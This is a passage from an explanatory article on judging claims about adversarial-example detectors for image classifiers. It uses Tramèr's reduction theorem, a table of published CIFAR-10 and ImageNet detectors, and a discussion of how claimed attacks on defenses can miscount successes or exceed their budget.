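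The 2021 results give a rough way to estimate today's best accuracy at 4/255. The leading model without extra data had a clean accuracy of 88.5%, so the 79% at 4/255 was about 60% of the way from the result at 8/255 to the clean accuracy. The same proportion today gives about 86%. A claim of 90% would still imply a record, but by around four points instead of eleven. It deserves close scrutiny, though the theorem is now a weaker reason to disbelieve it.

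The comparison also depends on the training data, because the construction uses the original detector and needs no new data. Today's record builds on a network by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), who trained their best model on 300 million synthetic images in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. A detector trained only on CIFAR-10 images should be compared with a lower benchmark, and a claim of 90% for it would be more surprising.

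The record is itself an upper limit. *MeanSparse* (2024) raised it from 73.71% to 75.28% by adding a step that removes small variations in the network's internal values and blocks part of the gradient. An adaptive attack on a smaller network lowered accuracy by only about 0.3 points more than ordinary PGD. A stronger attack could reduce the gain, but using the older figure of 73.71% would barely change the comparison.

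The theorem gives a stricter test for larger budgets. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy at 8/255 will level off near 90%, and they estimate from a small study that people do about as well on the attacked images. A detector with 95% robust accuracy at 16/255 would therefore imply that a classifier exists that is more accurate than people at 8/255.

A claim can also pass this comparison and still be doubtful. Yun and colleagues combined their detector with a classifier whose own robust accuracy was 6.84%, and reported 77.44% for the whole system. At a budget of 8/255, this result would imply a classifier no better than those of 2021. But almost all of the robustness comes from the detector, so the result depends on how well the attack accounted for the detector.

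### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr applied the theorem to 14 published detectors. Many papers didn't report robust error with detection, so he used the bound

robust error with detection ≤ false-positive rate + share of attacks missed + clean error.

A 2021 detector by Raghuram and colleagues had a clean error of 5% on CIFAR-10 and missed at most 19% of attacks with 20% false positives, at an L2 budget of 4. These rates add up to 44%, which implies a robust accuracy of at least 56%. The best classifier known to Tramèr had a robust accuracy of 10% at an L2 budget of 2. The sum counts some images twice, so the implied accuracy may be higher.

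For 12 of the 14 detectors, the claim implied a classifier better than the best known one. The table shows six of the 14, including both exceptions.

| Detector | Dataset and budget | Implied robust accuracy with detection | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2, 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | CIFAR-10, L2, 1.7 | at least 90% | 66% |
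| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, L2, 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* | ImageNet, L∞, 26/255 | at least 7% | 5% |
| *The Odds are Odd* | CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| Jha and colleagues | ImageNet, L∞, 2/255 | at least 30% | 55% |

Tramèr attributes most of the excess to weak testing. The great majority of the papers used only fixed attacks, but he treats their results as worst-case claims, as readers tend to. He also chose papers partly because their numbers were easy to convert, so 12 of 14 is not an estimate for detectors in general.

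The size of the gap matters more than the count. A lead of two points could come from a slightly weak attack, but a lead of 46 points is very hard to believe. A modest claim can also be wrong. Logit matching later reduced the detection rate of *The Odds are Odd*, one of the two exceptions, to zero.

A comparison of distances refutes Raghuram and colleagues' MNIST result without a theorem. They claimed that their detector misses at most 5% of attacks at an L2 budget of 8.9, but the average distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest digit of another class is much smaller. An attacker with that budget can usually turn the image into a real picture of a different digit, which the detector ought to accept.

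### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem doesn't account for how much computation the new classifier needs. To label a rejected input, the classifier must search a region of several thousand dimensions for an accepted input, and no known method can do this reliably for a neural network. So the theorem doesn't rule out a detector that works well even if every practical classifier is weak.

Whether this is likely depends on whether unlimited computation at test time would make classifiers more robust, which Tramèr doubts. Adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, which suggests that robustness is limited by a lack of data. For at least one artificial problem, researchers have proved that robustness requires more data no matter how much computation is available.

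There are exceptions in theory. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) describes work by Garg and colleagues, who used digital signatures to build classifiers that resist any attacker with realistic computing power, for a problem where no classifier resists an unlimited one. If every genuine input carries a signature, a detector can reject any input whose signature doesn't match. The theorem doesn't apply in such cases because its exhaustive search could find a forged input with the wrong label, but a real attacker cannot forge a new signature. Ordinary photographs carry no such signature, so this exception is a weak argument for a detector based on image statistics.

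Certified defenses give some evidence that the factor of two is realistic. In 2022 the best certified classifier that Tramèr considered had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and the certified detector of Sheikholeslami and colleagues had 37% at 8/255. At twice those budgets, the classifier had 33% and the detector had 32%. The detector runs efficiently, so in this case a practical method achieved about what the theorem's slow construction would.

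The proof also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The usual measure for adversarial patches, the number of adjacent pixels the attacker covers, doesn't obey it.

### Breaks that an attack did not achieve

An attacker can also use the wrong criterion. Counting every changed label as a success includes images that the defense rejected. For the invented defense scored earlier, this would give 70 successes out of 89 instead of 30. Counting images that the model already mislabelled when clean also inflates the result.

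An attack can also exceed the budget. Attacks that look for the smallest change have no fixed limit, so a high success rate means little without the size of the changes. Carlini and Wagner's attack on a defense that randomizes parts of the network succeeded 98% of the time, but the average L2 distance rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST and about fivefold, to 1.1, on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 changes were still invisible, but Carlini and Wagner called this the only one of the ten defenses they had not completely broken. A reviewer should measure the distance on the saved image files, because rounding the colours can change both the distance and the label.

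Sometimes the attacker breaks a defense that differs from the published one. Seven of the ten defenses that Carlini and Wagner studied had no public code, so they had to rebuild those seven. If a rebuilt detector performs worse than the original even against simple attacks, a successful attack on it is weaker evidence against the original.

An attack can also count as a success under the formula even though the model made no mistake. The formula keeps the original label y for every image within the budget, even if the attack has made a horse look like something else. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that the original label no longer fits about 10% of CIFAR-10 images after AutoAttack alters them at 8/255. Their best model failed on about 26% of test images, so ambiguous images could account for a large part of its measured error. The study was small, and the share of such images probably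 differs for other models, since attacks on robust networks tend to produce images that also confuse people. A defense that can reject inputs may reject such an image.

A claimed break is much easier to check than a claimed defense. The attacker can share the altered images, and the defender can run the original system on them, measure how far they are from the unaltered images, and look at them. Tramèr and colleagues offered their code or adversarial examples to the designers of all thirteen defenses they attacked. The designers of twelve agreed that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.
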